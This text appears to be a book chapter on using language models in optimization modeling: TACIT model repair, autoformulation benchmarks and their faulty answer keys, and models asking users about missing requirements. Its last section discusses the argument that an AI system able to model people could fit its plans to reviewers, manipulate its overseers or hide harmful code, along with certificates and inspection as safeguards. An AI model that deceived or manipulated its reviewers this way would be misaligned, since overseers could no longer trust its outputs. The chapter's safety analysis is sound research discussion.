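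Inverse optimization tries to explain a plan that someone chose by looking for model parameters that would make it optimal. The simplest version keeps the constraints fixed and changes the objective as little as possible.

In Bouscary and colleagues' motor factory, the model maximized $2x + 5y$ for $x$ motors and $y$ machines, and the planner changed its plan from $(0,3)$ to $(2,2)$. Let $a$ be the value of a motor and $b$ the value of a machine. The planner's choice has to be at least as good as the three serious alternatives, $(0,3)$, $(3,1)$ and $(4,0)$:

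$$2a + 2b \ge 3b, \qquad 2a + 2b \ge 3a + b, \qquad 2a + 2b \ge 4a.$$

These conditions simplify to $a \le b \le 2a$. The original values, $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, violate $b \le 2a$. The smallest total change that fixes this is to raise the value of a motor from 2 to 2.5, which makes the two plans tie. At 2.6, the planner's choice is strictly better.

This explains the correction perfectly, but the real fault was the missing rule that every machine needs a motor. The table compares four repairs that all turn $(0,3)$ into $(2,2)$. In the comparison, the factory then expands and the limits in its two constraints double from 10 and 4 to 20 and 8.

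| Repair | Plan before expansion | Plan after expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Every machine needs a motor ($x \ge y$) | 2 motors, 2 machines | 4 motors, 4 machines |
| At most two machines ($y \le 2$) | 2 motors, 2 machines | 6 motors, 2 machines |
| At least one motor ($x \ge 1$) | 2 motors, 2 machines | 1 motor, 6 machines |
| A motor is worth 2.6 instead of 2 | 2 motors, 2 machines | 1 motor, 6 machines |

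If the planner then chose four of each, only the first repair in the table would still be consistent with the planner's choices. Corrections made under different conditions are therefore more useful than repeated corrections of the same case. But even many corrections leave some ambiguity. A person who knows what a machine is would have guessed the right rule from the first correction.

### Repairing models with TACIT

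Bouscary and colleagues at MIT and Microsoft Research built TACIT, which combines inverse optimization with a language model's general knowledge. It receives the faulty optimization model and a set of past cases, each with the original recommendation and the planner's final decision. Without asking the planner any questions, it looks for a repaired model in which the planner's decisions are optimal or nearly so and the rejected recommendations are worse.

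TACIT searches in two directions. In the bottom-up search, a solver looks for a simple inequality that holds for every plan the planner chose and fails for as many of the rejected plans as possible. The language model then tidies it up and generalizes it. In one staffing problem, the solver found

$$0.5\,x_{3,7} + 0.5\,x_{5,7} - 0.5 \le 0,$$

which means that employees 3 and 5 can't both work on day 7. The language model extended this to every day, which was the missing rule.

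In the top-down search, the language model proposes a rule with the numbers left blank, and the solver fills them in. For a shipping problem, it proposed that goods travel in batches of a fixed size, and the solver found that the size was two. The top-down search can also add variables. For example, if planners dislike routes over a certain length, the optimization model may need a yes-or-no variable for each vehicle to record whether its route is too long. The bottom-up search can't find such a rule because it uses only the variables already in the optimization model. TACIT also adjusts the objective to see whether that improves a proposed repair.

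The researchers tested TACIT on 38 faulty models of nine types, including depot location, vehicle routing and staffing. They counted a model as repaired only if its solutions were feasible and within 1% of the best possible on all 256 new instances. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the language model, TACIT repaired 30 of the 38 models (78.9%) in at least one of five runs. The best alternative, having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the model's code by itself, repaired 23 (60.5%).

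A company would probably care more about the average run, in which TACIT repaired 64.2% and the language model alone repaired 46.8%. Two older methods, which learn to predict planners' changes and pull the solution toward them, repaired none. TACIT's language model and its optimization both seem to matter. With a weaker language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full system repaired 45.3% in an average run, while the best version with only one of the two parts repaired 21.1%.

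### Real planners make mistakes

Bouscary and colleagues wrote the correct model for each of the 38 problems themselves, then solved it to produce the "planner's" decisions. Every correction therefore reflected a real rule that stayed the same from case to case. None came from an old habit or a wish to protect a department's staff, as some planners' corrections in the field studies may have.

One experiment used imperfect corrections, up to 5% worse than the best plan, and the average repair rate with the weaker language model fell slightly, from 45.3% to 40.5%. But these corrections still satisfied every constraint in the correct model, whereas real planners sometimes break rules that the company wants to keep.

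TACIT would handle this badly. It starts by deleting any constraint that one of the planner's decisions violates, and it rejects any repair that would rule out one of those decisions. If a dispatcher once kept a driver on the road past the legal limit, TACIT would delete the limit on drivers' hours and could restore it only in a weaker form. With Zara's data, it might have learned to cut prices whenever the stock would outlast the sale.

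The tests also provided plenty of corrections. TACIT normally learned from 128 cases, and the planner had changed the recommendation in at least half of them, whereas Alibaba's workers changed about one package in 17. The shortage of data may matter less than the mistakes, though, since TACIT with the weaker language model still repaired 36.3% of the models with only 32 cases.

A company could reduce these risks by first removing overrides that nobody can justify. Because TACIT writes its repairs as ordinary constraints, the company could also show each proposed rule to the people who would have to work with it. A supervisor can quickly confirm that employees 3 and 5 should never work on the same day, and may also know that the rule is no longer needed because one of them left last month.

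## Can language models do the formulating?

TACIT repairs an optimization model that somebody has already built. In autoformulation, a language model builds the whole optimization model from a description in ordinary language. For example, someone types in the depot problem with its costs and four customers. The language model chooses variables, writes the objective and constraints, and turns them into a program that calls a solver. The system then runs the program. If it crashes or the solver finds no solution, many systems return the error message to the language model so it can revise the program.

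Researchers usually grade the formulation by comparing its optimal value with an answer key. This is quick, and it accepts any equivalent way of writing the constraints. But a wrong formulation can also have the right optimal value. Suppose the language model adds a constraint that exactly one depot must open. The lowest cost is still 200, so the formulation passes. If a far delivery cost 70 instead of 40, though, its best solution would be to open one depot at a total cost of 260, when opening both would cost 240.

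In *OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), experts checked 30 randomly chosen formulations that had passed this kind of test, and all 30 were correct. A sample that small can't rule out an error rate of almost 10%. In Robbins and colleagues' tests of reformulations, a similar check accepted seven of the 12 invalid pairs. The two results are compatible, because even if a check misses many wrong formulations, most of those it accepts will be correct when most of those tested are correct.

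### From word problems to industrial cases

Research on autoformulation began to grow quickly with NL4Opt, a 2022 competition. According to *Large Language Models for Operations Research*, it had two tasks: finding the objective, constraints and variables in a text, and building a model from them. In *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025) count 289 test problems, most of them simple. The graders compared the coefficients in each model with those in a reference model, which is stricter than comparing optimal values.

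OptiMUS gives a language model several roles, such as formulator and programmer, and passes the problem between them in a fixed order. ORLM instead trains small open models on thousands of artificial problems. ORLM also introduces IndustryOR, a benchmark of 100 problems based on industrial cases.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the latest OptiMUS solved 37% of the problems in IndustryOR. *ORPilot* reports 46% for its own system with the same language model, and 75% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Switching from OptiMUS to the *ORPilot* system added 9 percentage points, and switching the language model added another 29.

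### Faulty answer keys

These scores are hard to interpret because many of the benchmark problems are faulty. Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts look for errors, and at least three people confirmed each error. Zhang and colleagues' team of faculty and PhD students reviewed three benchmarks four times over a month. The table shows the share of problems each group found faulty.

| Benchmark | Xiao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
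|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | at least 26% | – |
| IndustryOR | at least 54% | 50% |
| Mamo-Complex | at least 24% | 51% |
| OptMATH | – | 41% |

The faults included missing data, wrong answers, problems with no solution, and descriptions that didn't make clear whether a quantity had to be a whole number. The two groups disagree about Mamo-Complex, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues also counted descriptions that only needed clarification.

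A low score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a language model can't formulate problems. Zhang and colleagues tested one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, before and after correcting the three benchmarks, and its accuracy rose from 40–60% to 70–90%.

High scores are suspect too, because a system trained on similar data can learn to reproduce the mistakes in the answer key. When Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on the original training data, its accuracy on the corrected tests fell from 68% to 58%. Training on cleaned data raised it to 82%.

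Correcting a benchmark also requires judgment. The next table shows GPT-5's accuracy on versions corrected by several groups. GPT-5 could see the solver's output and revise its program over five rounds. In the last column, it also received hints from Zhang and colleagues' experts about common mistakes.

| Benchmark | Corrected by | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | Zhang and colleagues | 83% | 85% |
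| | Three other groups | 68–71% | 69–78% |
| Mamo-Complex | Zhang and colleagues | 89% | 93% |
| | Two other groups | 66–74% | 86–90% |

On Mamo-Complex, the hints added only 4 points on Zhang and colleagues' version but 16 to 20 on the others. Under one hint for transport problems, goods may pass through another location on the way unless the description forbids it, though a reader could reasonably assume the opposite. Zhang and colleagues had already clarified ambiguous descriptions in their version. Much of GPT-5's apparent weakness on the other versions was therefore probably due to differing interpretations of the text.

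GPT-5 also scored 90% on the corrected OptMATH, so its scores on clear and complete descriptions ranged from 83% to 90%. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5 came out in 2025, so the best current models probably do better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that a company could run on its own computers, and it scored between 79% and 92% with the hints.

### Letting the model run its code

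Human modelers rarely get a program right without running it. In *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models gain from running and revising their code. They tested 11 small Qwen models (0.6 to 27 billion parameters) on 2,634 problems from nine benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | One attempt | Running and revising |
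|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.5% | 72.5% |

The gain of 6 points for the strongest model is probably a better guide to what capable models get from revising than the gain of 49 points for Qwen3-14B. With only one attempt, Qwen3-14B did far worse than a model less than a third of its size. It is unlikely to be that much worse at formulation, so many of its programs probably failed for some trivial reason that an error message made obvious. GPT-5 gained 8 points on OptMATH from four rounds of revision, but less than 1 on IndustryOR.

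Revision can also fix errors that don't crash the program. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a program ran without errors, but its plan stored more goods than the warehouse could hold. The language model detected this in the output and found a reversed inequality. This check resembles the "laugh test" at the Federal Energy Administration, except that the language model also repairs the mistake. The check works only if the problem description contains the rule that the plan breaks.

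Luo and colleagues also had each model write out the sets, parameters, variables, objective and constraints before writing any code. This helped some models a lot and made others slightly worse. Qwen3.5-9B gained another 2.3 points but used 84% more text.

### When the numbers are in tables

Most benchmarks include every number in the problem description, ready to use. At a real company, the numbers are in spreadsheets, often in the wrong form. A routing model, for instance, needs the distance between each pair of stops, but the company may have only their coordinates. ORPilot has a separate step in which a language model writes and runs a program to calculate the missing parameters. Another part of the system asks the user for tables and changes its request if the user doesn't have them.

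Liu and colleagues tested ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both since superseded), on this kind of work. The researchers moved the numbers into tables and sometimes added irrelevant columns. In some tasks, the model had to derive a parameter, such as profit from revenue and expenses, and in others it had to predict a future value from at least seven past ones.

The highest average score was 0.77, including partial credit. If the correct cost is 200, an answer of 220 earns 0.9, while a program that doesn't run earns 0. Scores generally fell when the numbers moved into tables, because the language models had trouble matching the names in the model file to the values in the data file.

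That is an encoding problem, and the test made it worse than it would be in practice. The language models had to write in AMPL and got only one attempt, so they couldn't use error messages to fix their work. The results therefore show that raw data causes trouble, but not how much would remain if the models could revise.

### When the description leaves something out

*SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) took 1,723 complete problems and hid the numbers that affected the solution most. For example, a factory with 50 skilled workers became one with "some quantity" of them. A language model, GPT-5.3-Codex, wrote a program anyway and filled the gaps with guesses. The system then compared the numbers in the program with those in the description, asked the user about any missing from the description, and put the answers into the program.

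Depending on the benchmark, the system got 6% to 34% of the optimal values right without asking questions and 27% to 88% when it asked them. It asked an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions per problem. Asking first about the numbers with the largest estimated effect made almost no difference, probably because the system could usually ask about all of them.

The worst result, 27%, was on the 211 problems of Mamo-Complex. The system scored only 46% there even when nothing was hidden, so most of its failures had little to do with the missing numbers. Sadeghi and colleagues appear to have used the uncorrected benchmark, so faulty answers in it may be partly responsible for the low scores. The simulated user was ideal in that it knew every hidden number and gave it exactly, even when the system had only asked whether the number was above some level.

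Missing numbers are fairly easy to notice, because a program can't run without them. A missing rule leaves no such gap.

*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice missing requirements. The researchers took 100 complete problems, left the numbers visible and hid 178 requirements, such as whether a courier must return to the starting point or whether the company may postpone an order. A simulated user knew the requirements but answered only what the language model asked. The language model could ask up to 20 rounds of questions before declaring itself ready to build the optimization model. It succeeded on a case if it had asked about every important hidden requirement by then.

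Claude Opus 4.8 did best, scoring 58% both when it asked open questions and when it had to offer a choice of answers. GPT-5.5 scored 45% when it had to offer a choice of answers. The models usually failed by making an unstated assumption, for example that every courier returns to the start.

Ge and colleagues also built a system that keeps a list of unresolved points and bases its questions on them. When the questions offered a choice of answers, the system raised the success rate of another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 51% to 68%, but the number of questions rose from about two to ten. When the questions were open, the system helped less and stopped too early in 41% of runs.

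A language model fails this test if it misses even one of several important requirements, or if it assumes something without asking, even when the assumption is right. For example, it fails if it assumes that a courier returns to the start, although couriers usually do. The test therefore measures how thoroughly a language model asks questions, and the failure rate is probably higher than the share of final models that would be wrong.

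Users also get details wrong. She and colleagues had a language model rewrite problem descriptions as if the user were unsure or misremembered something. One rewritten description gave a budget of $3,500 instead of the real $3,000. Vague wording can suggest that a number is unreliable, but it doesn't reveal the right one. Of the 414 test descriptions, 323 contained at least one error that nobody could correct from the text alone. The researchers introduced these errors deliberately, so this share doesn't show how often real descriptions contain such errors.

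Working from the text alone, their system got the right optimal value for 37% of the descriptions with GPT-5.1, 39% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 45% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model they trained for the task, based on Qwen3-32B, reached 60%.

Careful reading alone can't explain that last figure. Only 22% of the descriptions contained enough information to correct every error, so in at least 38% the trained model got the right value without that information. Some errors may not have affected the optimal value. In other cases, the model must have guessed, and it could have learned which guesses tend to work because the training descriptions contained the same kinds of errors. Real users may make different ones. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.1 did better when it received two or three flawed descriptions of the same problem, which together gave it information it could not get from one.

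### 3,488 conversations about school start times

In all these tests, the user knows the missing fact and only has to state it. Drossman and colleagues studied a harder case, in which people discover what they want by looking at proposals. They used a small version of San Francisco's start-time problem, with ten schools, 5,857 students and three possible start times, which gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ schedules.

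Language models played the stakeholders. Each cared about three things: when one particular school starts, how many students start at the busiest time, and how much start times change on average. A stakeholder's satisfaction with a schedule was

$$U = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + w_3 f_3,$$

where the weights add up to 1. The first term, $f_1$, is 1 for the school's preferred time, ½ for the middle time and 0 for the remaining one. The other two are 1 if the schedule stays within the stakeholder's limit and 0 if it doesn't. A parent with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 whose school gets the middle time, in a schedule that meets only the limit on students, would have a satisfaction of $0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45$.

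The stakeholders were not allowed to reveal this formula. A parent might say that mornings are hard for the family, and another language model, the optimization agent, had to work out what that meant for the schedule. Some stakeholders spoke vaguely and others gave targets. Each could also use a tool to evaluate a proposed schedule. Half of them could see only whether the schedule was the best possible for them, and the rest could also see which wishes it met.

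Combining 109 sets of preferences with the two ways of speaking and the two versions of the tool gave 436 stakeholders. Each talked to eight optimization agents, and the 3,488 conversations cost about $800 in total. The table shows results for the best-equipped agent, using GPT-4.1. The scores are satisfaction as a share of the highest level the stakeholder could reach.

| Interaction | Average score | Best possible schedule |
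|---|---|---|
| None (starting schedule) | 0.56 | 8% |
| One exchange | 0.70 | 17% |
| One exchange, with the stakeholder told to share everything | 0.75 | 26% |
| Conversation of up to 20 turns | 0.93 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives the 17% figure for stakeholders who try to share everything at once, but its results show 26%. Conversation still did much better. A typical stakeholder asked for a later start and objected to crowding only after seeing a schedule that put too many students into one time slot.

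Part of the advantage comes from having more attempts. A conversation could produce many schedules, of which the researchers counted the best, while a single exchange produced only one new schedule. Stakeholders could also tell from the evaluation tool when to keep going. Real parents don't know whether a better schedule exists, so they might settle for a decent one or hold out for an impossible one. Among vague speakers whose tool gave only a yes or no, the success rate was 44%.

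The design of the optimization agent also mattered. An agent that resembled an ordinary chatbot and had no background information found the best schedule for 31% of stakeholders. A prompt that described the district and supplied a basic model, along with software that ran the solver, raised this to 50%. Showing the agent solutions as readable schedules brought it to 55%. The version that reached 65% could only fix or forbid a school's start time, change the weight of an objective or put a limit on it, or remove a constraint, and it didn't write code. Drossman and colleagues report that these differences shrank with newer language models, up to GPT-5.

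The best agent in the main comparison therefore did little formulation. People had already chosen the variables, written the objectives and decided which changes a stakeholder might want. The agent had to match statements like "mornings are hard" to the right change.

The simulated stakeholders also never wanted anything outside the model. They cared only about start times, numbers of students and average changes, all of which the agent could adjust. A real parent might care whether an older child gets home in time to look after a younger one, which depends on two schools at once. Each conversation involved only one stakeholder, so none required the compromises between people that were much of the difficulty in Boston.

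GPT-4.1 also played both sides, and a language model may interpret a copy of itself more accurately than it would a real parent. Simulation makes it easy to compare agents under identical conditions, which would be hard with real families. The 65% is useful for that comparison, but it isn't an estimate of how often real people would get the schedule they wanted.

### Skill or missing information?

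Language models have come furthest with encoding, one of the four jobs in formulation. They write solver code for small problems and fix many of their own mistakes. They can also choose a workable structure for most problems described clearly and completely. However, the problems in these tests are short. Xiao and colleagues counted an average of about 14 variables and constraints in total per problem in IndustryOR, the most complex of the seven benchmarks they examined. Good results on these problems don't guarantee good results on a model with dozens of interacting rules.

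Language models can partly supply the numbers by calculating or forecasting them from a company's data. These tests provide the least evidence about framing. Ge and colleagues come closest to testing it, but in their cases a complete description exists and the language model only has to recover it. None of the tests resembles the slow elevator case, where an accurate description still led to the wrong objective.

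The remaining difficulty is partly a lack of skill. When Claude Opus 4.8 declares itself ready without asking whether couriers must return, it misses information it could have obtained with one question. Newer models or better prompts may well fix this, as they have fixed much of the trouble models had with writing code.

Better questions help less when the person answering doesn't know the answers. If an assistant asked the analyst at the depot company's head office about refused deliveries, the analyst would say there were none, because they didn't know of any. The simulated users in these studies had every answer, so no assistant had to find someone else to ask.

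Some of the missing information doesn't exist yet. No one at the depot company has decided whether it would pay 20 to serve a distant customer from nearby, and Boston's officials never settled what a fair schedule was. A language model can identify a missing decision and show the consequences of each choice, but the company or the district still has to decide.

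## What the record implies for solvers that know nothing about people

A language model can guess that a courier returns to the starting point because its training text is full of information about how people live and work. Some AI safety researchers think powerful systems would be safer without such information. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), where "human model" means a system's picture of people.

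### The case for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs the mass transit for a new city. Engineers test it on made-up cities, and it produces reasonable-looking designs, supported by arguments and statistics. If the system has no model of humans, the designs probably look good because they are good. A system with such a model may instead have fitted its designs to the reviewers' judgment. They compare this second case to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that a high score is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

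Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve all of those and a fifth of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is then

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 0.2} \approx 83\%.$$

This figure would fall to 56%, even with equally careful reviewers, if a system predicted them well enough to get 80% of its bad designs approved.

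The other main argument is that bugs could do more harm in a system that models people. If a coding mistake reversed the sign of the objective, a system that solves abstract puzzles would pursue something pointless, but one that represents what people want might pursue what they most want to avoid. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system hide its activity or manipulate the people in charge. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system that models people in enough detail might create simulated minds that can suffer.

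Leaving people out could also make a system easier to monitor. By examining its internals, engineers might learn to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people. It would probably be much harder to tell whether a system was honestly trying to understand people or trying to manipulate them. One version of the proposal, called STEM AI, relies on this difference. Engineers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to check that it doesn't reason about anything else.

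### What makes it difficult

Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their arguments decisive, and they list several difficulties. The most relevant to operations research is formulation, since somebody has to specify each task without referring to people. They would leave this work to people or to other systems without human models, which rules out using an ordinary language model.

They also concede that explicit objectives usually leave out something people care about. Even a seemingly neutral task reveals a little about whoever set it, and for some tasks, modeling people may be the best way to perform well.

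Training a system without information about people has its own dangers. If engineers grade only the results, the system may get them by methods nobody understands, but grading its reasoning would give it information about the graders. A very capable system that started out knowing nothing about people might also learn about them later, if that helped it get more resources. And a system that can't reason about people can't help researchers align other AI systems with human values, although its inventions might make those systems easier to build.

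### Checking a plan without trusting the solver

Conventional solvers come close to what Kumar and Garrabrant want, though the two don't discuss optimization software. The solver for the depot model receives a list of coefficients. The names in the file might reveal that one column is a depot and another a delivery, but the solver doesn't use them. The knowledge about people stays with the modeler and the company's staff.

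People can also check independently whether a plan is optimal. For an LP, the solver returns a multiplier for each constraint along with the plan. At the steel mill, the best plan was 6,000 tons of bands and 1,400 tons of coils, for a profit of 192,000 dollars. The multipliers are 4,200 for the limit on mill time and 4 for the limit on bands:

$$\begin{aligned}
4{,}200\left(\tfrac{X_B}{200} + \tfrac{X_C}{140}\right) = 21X_B + 30X_C &\le 168{,}000 \\
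4X_B &\le 24{,}000 \\[2pt]
\hline
25X_B + 30X_C &\le 192{,}000
\end{aligned}$$

The left side of the last line is the mill's profit, so no plan can earn more than 192,000 dollars. Anyone can verify this by hand, whether the multipliers came from a reliable program, a buggy one or a manipulative AI system.

A nonsensical plan will pass the same check if the model is wrong. With orders for bands at 10,000 tons, the second line becomes $4X_B \le 40{,}000$ and the bound rises to 208,000 dollars. The mill's plan for minus 1,400 tons of coils earns exactly that amount, so the proof that it is optimal is valid, even though the mill can't carry it out.

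For a MILP, the proof has to cover every branch the solver discarded. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a file in which the solver records its proof in exact arithmetic so that a separate program can check it. The file covers only the problem that remains after presolve, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake in presolve. AI agents can now build checkers too, as *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes for solvers used in logic programming.

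Such proofs take extra work, and in some fields nobody provides them. Pandey (2026), in *The Refutation Gap*, searched for the smallest circuits that perform certain calculations using one type of logic gate. A working circuit proves that its size is possible, but the claim that no smaller one exists usually rests on trust in a solver. Pandey obtained independently checked proofs for 111 of 121 such claims, and the other ten follow from a simple counting argument. Checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. By contrast, the record circuit for one step of the AES encryption standard, which has 88 gates, was found using OpenAI models. The researchers published no lower bound, and simple counting shows only that any such circuit needs at least 32 gates.

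If a company can use certificates to catch every false claim of optimality, it matters much less for optimality whether the solver has a model of people. Such a model could still matter where the certificate leaves a choice. Depots A and B both cost 200, so a solver with a hidden preference for one of them could choose it and still pass the check. Both points are inferences from how certificates work, and Kumar and Garrabrant don't make either of them.

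Researchers who build checking tools say that the tools don't check whether the model fits the real problem. Jin and colleagues note that a proof of optimality takes the model as given, and that a modeler must still judge whether it suits the application. *RPX* (2026), which certifies reformulations of MILPs, leaves the translation from ordinary language to a separate check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns of the same gap in computer-checked mathematics. If an AI system translates "odd" as "prime", the proof language Lean can still accept the result, but the theorem is no longer the intended one.

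### How people get into the input

A solver stays ignorant of people only if its input reveals little about them, which is hard to arrange in operations research. A model may include the constraints that customer 3 refuses afternoon deliveries and that employees 3 and 5 can't work on the same day. These do no harm in a conventional solver, which keeps nothing from one instance to the next. But a solver that learned from thousands of companies' models could find patterns in when people work, what they refuse and how much they will pay.

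Overrides reveal even more about people. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is a system that accurately predicts whether people will approve of an outcome. A log of accepted and rejected plans is good training data for such a system, so a company that trained its solver to avoid overrides would be building the kind of model they warn against. The company could instead have people use the log to correct the optimization model, and leave the solver unchanged. This is also an inference, because Kumar and Garrabrant don't discuss overrides.

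Avoiding predictions of human behavior can lead to worse results. At Alibaba, packing became faster once researchers predicted which packages workers would move to larger boxes. But their program predicted only one kind of behavior, and such a narrow program probably poses little risk of manipulation. A company could also give its predictions, as ordinary numbers, to a solver that knows nothing about people.

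### Stronger solvers and faulty models

A stronger solver can make a faulty model more harmful. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes research on AI systems that optimize a substitute for the real goal. More optimization widens the gap between the substitute and the goal, and the substitute causes this gap whatever the system's intent. Dantzig's diet of bouillon cubes is a simple case, since the computer had no model of people and its menus were still inedible.

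*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this problem. Under its assumptions, a capable enough agent that maximizes an imperfect measure of success causes a catastrophe unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of information. But if the agent's abilities are limited enough, maximizing some imperfect measure still improves on current results.

Conventional solvers only set the variables in the model, which limits the damage from a wrong objective. The depot solver can recommend a bad location, but it has no way to influence whether the finance director approves it. The damage could still be large if the variables determine a whole country's medicine supply.

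A solver's blindness to people may also change which mistakes get past reviewers. A blind solver exploits gaps in the model whether or not anyone would notice. Some of the resulting plans are absurd, and people reject them. A system that could predict its reviewers and had learned to seek their approval might find the gaps they would miss. This extends Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits to faulty models, and it is probably the best reason to prefer a blind solver. The record of operations research can't confirm it, because the case histories don't compare blind solvers with solvers that model their reviewers.

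### Four ways to divide the work

If the solver has no human model, someone or something else has to supply the knowledge of people. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who holds the human model | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert modelers use a blind solver | The modelers, planners and other staff | They omit something or choose the wrong goal, and there are too few experts |
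| A language model translates for a blind solver | The language model and its users | The language model guesses without asking, or persuades users to accept a bad model |
| Blind solvers work only on fully specified problems | The people who choose the problems and use the results | The formal statement is wrong, or people misuse a correct answer |
| People inspect each plan and the solver tries again | The people who inspect the plans | They approve a plan whose fault they can't see |

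Expert modelers have by far the longest record. Their failures often come from missing information or disputed goals, as in Boston, and colleagues can ask them about their assumptions. But experts can also shape a model to please a client, so removing models of people from the software doesn't make an audit fully independent.

Language models could help with the shortage of experts. *IR2Solve* (2026) calls a language model once to turn a problem description into a strictly structured list of variables, constraints and objectives. Ordinary programs then check the list and build the optimization model for Gurobi. In *ParetoChat* (2026), a language model helps users express their preferences, while a separate optimizer searches for solutions.

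The danger of manipulation then moves to the language model, which deals directly with the user. But the language model doesn't have to be the most powerful part of the system, and an expert can read the optimization model it produces. This arrangement may therefore keep some of the safety benefit of a solver that knows nothing about people, although this is an inference that nobody seems to have tested.

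Silent mistakes, such as the guessed numbers that Sadeghi and colleagues studied, are a better-documented problem. Automatic checks don't fully solve it. *ORSMT* (2026) points out that neither passing tests nor a favorable review by a language model establishes that the code matches the mathematics.

In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a software engineering experiment, AI agents fixed 85.0% of a set of real software problems without help. Having them write a formal specification and check their code against it didn't improve the results. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the success rate rose to between 94.0% and 96.2%. Part of the gain came from learning which functions were involved, but the specification still raised the success rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points for agents that already knew this.

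Using language models in place of the people affected is riskier. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) tested them as a source of preferences for hospital planning. In emergency department planning, the language models' choices depended on the order in which the options appeared. Allowing for uncertainty in the preferences changed the recommended decision in 15 of 22 comparisons, but it couldn't establish that the preferences matched those of real stakeholders.

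Solvers that know nothing about people seem best suited to mathematics, where people can state a problem completely, but even there the first statement is often wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. Contributors have fixed 291 cases in which the formal version didn't match the intended one. At least 83% of these were errors in translating wording that was accurate and explicit. In another case, attempts to formalize a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős revealed that the published version lacked several necessary conditions.

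AI systems don't reliably catch such errors themselves. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports three wrong statements that went undetected through several rounds of AI self-review until a person constructed counterexamples. Still, a mathematician can often correct a formal statement without interviewing anyone, but could not learn about customer 3's afternoons through mathematics alone.

A collection of statements prepared in advance also makes it easier to accept results from AI systems that people don't trust. OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Its Lean proof used the statement already in the collection, with only technical changes, so readers had less reason to suspect that the company had chosen a statement to suit its proof.

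Most planning problems don't come with a vetted formal statement, so limiting blind solvers to fully specified fields would exclude much of operations research. Kumar and Garrabrant also doubt that solving fully specified problems is enough, since access to a superintelligent theorem prover wouldn't by itself produce a future that people want.

Solving a problem repeatedly and inspecting the results is useful even in mathematics. Automated provers regularly attempt to prove and disprove the statements in the Lean collection, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find faulty statements. The simulated conversations about school start times also worked better when stakeholders could react to proposals. But Drossman and colleagues conclude that expertise in operations research is important for designing the agent that makes those proposals.

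Inspection creates some of the pressure that Kumar and Garrabrant worry about. If engineers keep changing a system until its plans pass review, they may end up with one whose faults the reviewers can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than in a system that optimizes for approval. It should be weaker still with a conventional solver, because reviewers normally correct the model, not the solver. Training the solver on their verdicts would remove this protection.

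A company could combine these arrangements by having a language model draft the optimization model, asking the transport manager and an expert to read it, solving it with a blind solver, and inspecting the plan before sending out any vans.

### The strongest solvers learned from human text

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training AI in computer-generated environments instead of on human text and video. A developer who did so today might have to accept a weaker solver, a practical obstacle that was less obvious in 2019. The agents that recently solved open MIPLIB instances run on general language models, which learned from text written by and about people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a clear trend toward general-purpose systems.

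However, a language model can write a blind solver instead of acting as one. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) tested an agent-written program on ten scheduling problems in which many jobs compete for the same machines. With one processor core, its schedules were on average 0.73% longer than the proven lower bound, compared with 3.60% and 4.49% for two commercial solvers. On two of the problems, its schedule matched the lower bound and is therefore optimal.

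The finished program presumably contains no model of people, even though the AI system that wrote it has one. The AI system could have hidden something harmful in the code, but engineers can run the program in isolation and check each schedule against the bound. This would be a practical compromise, though it doesn't protect against manipulation while the language model is still working.

Other proposals limit AI systems differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests a general AI system that doesn't act as an agent could generate training data for a narrow one, in a field chosen to exclude persuasion and hacking. That data might still carry traces of the human text it derives from. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes research on limiting a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence. One method is "machine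 unlearning", which suppresses particular knowledge after training.

The nonprofit LawZero wants to remove an AI's goals rather than its knowledge of people. Its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a system that makes honest predictions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could presumably still predict what customers and planners would do, so it might help with formulation in ways that a solver without that knowledge couldn't.
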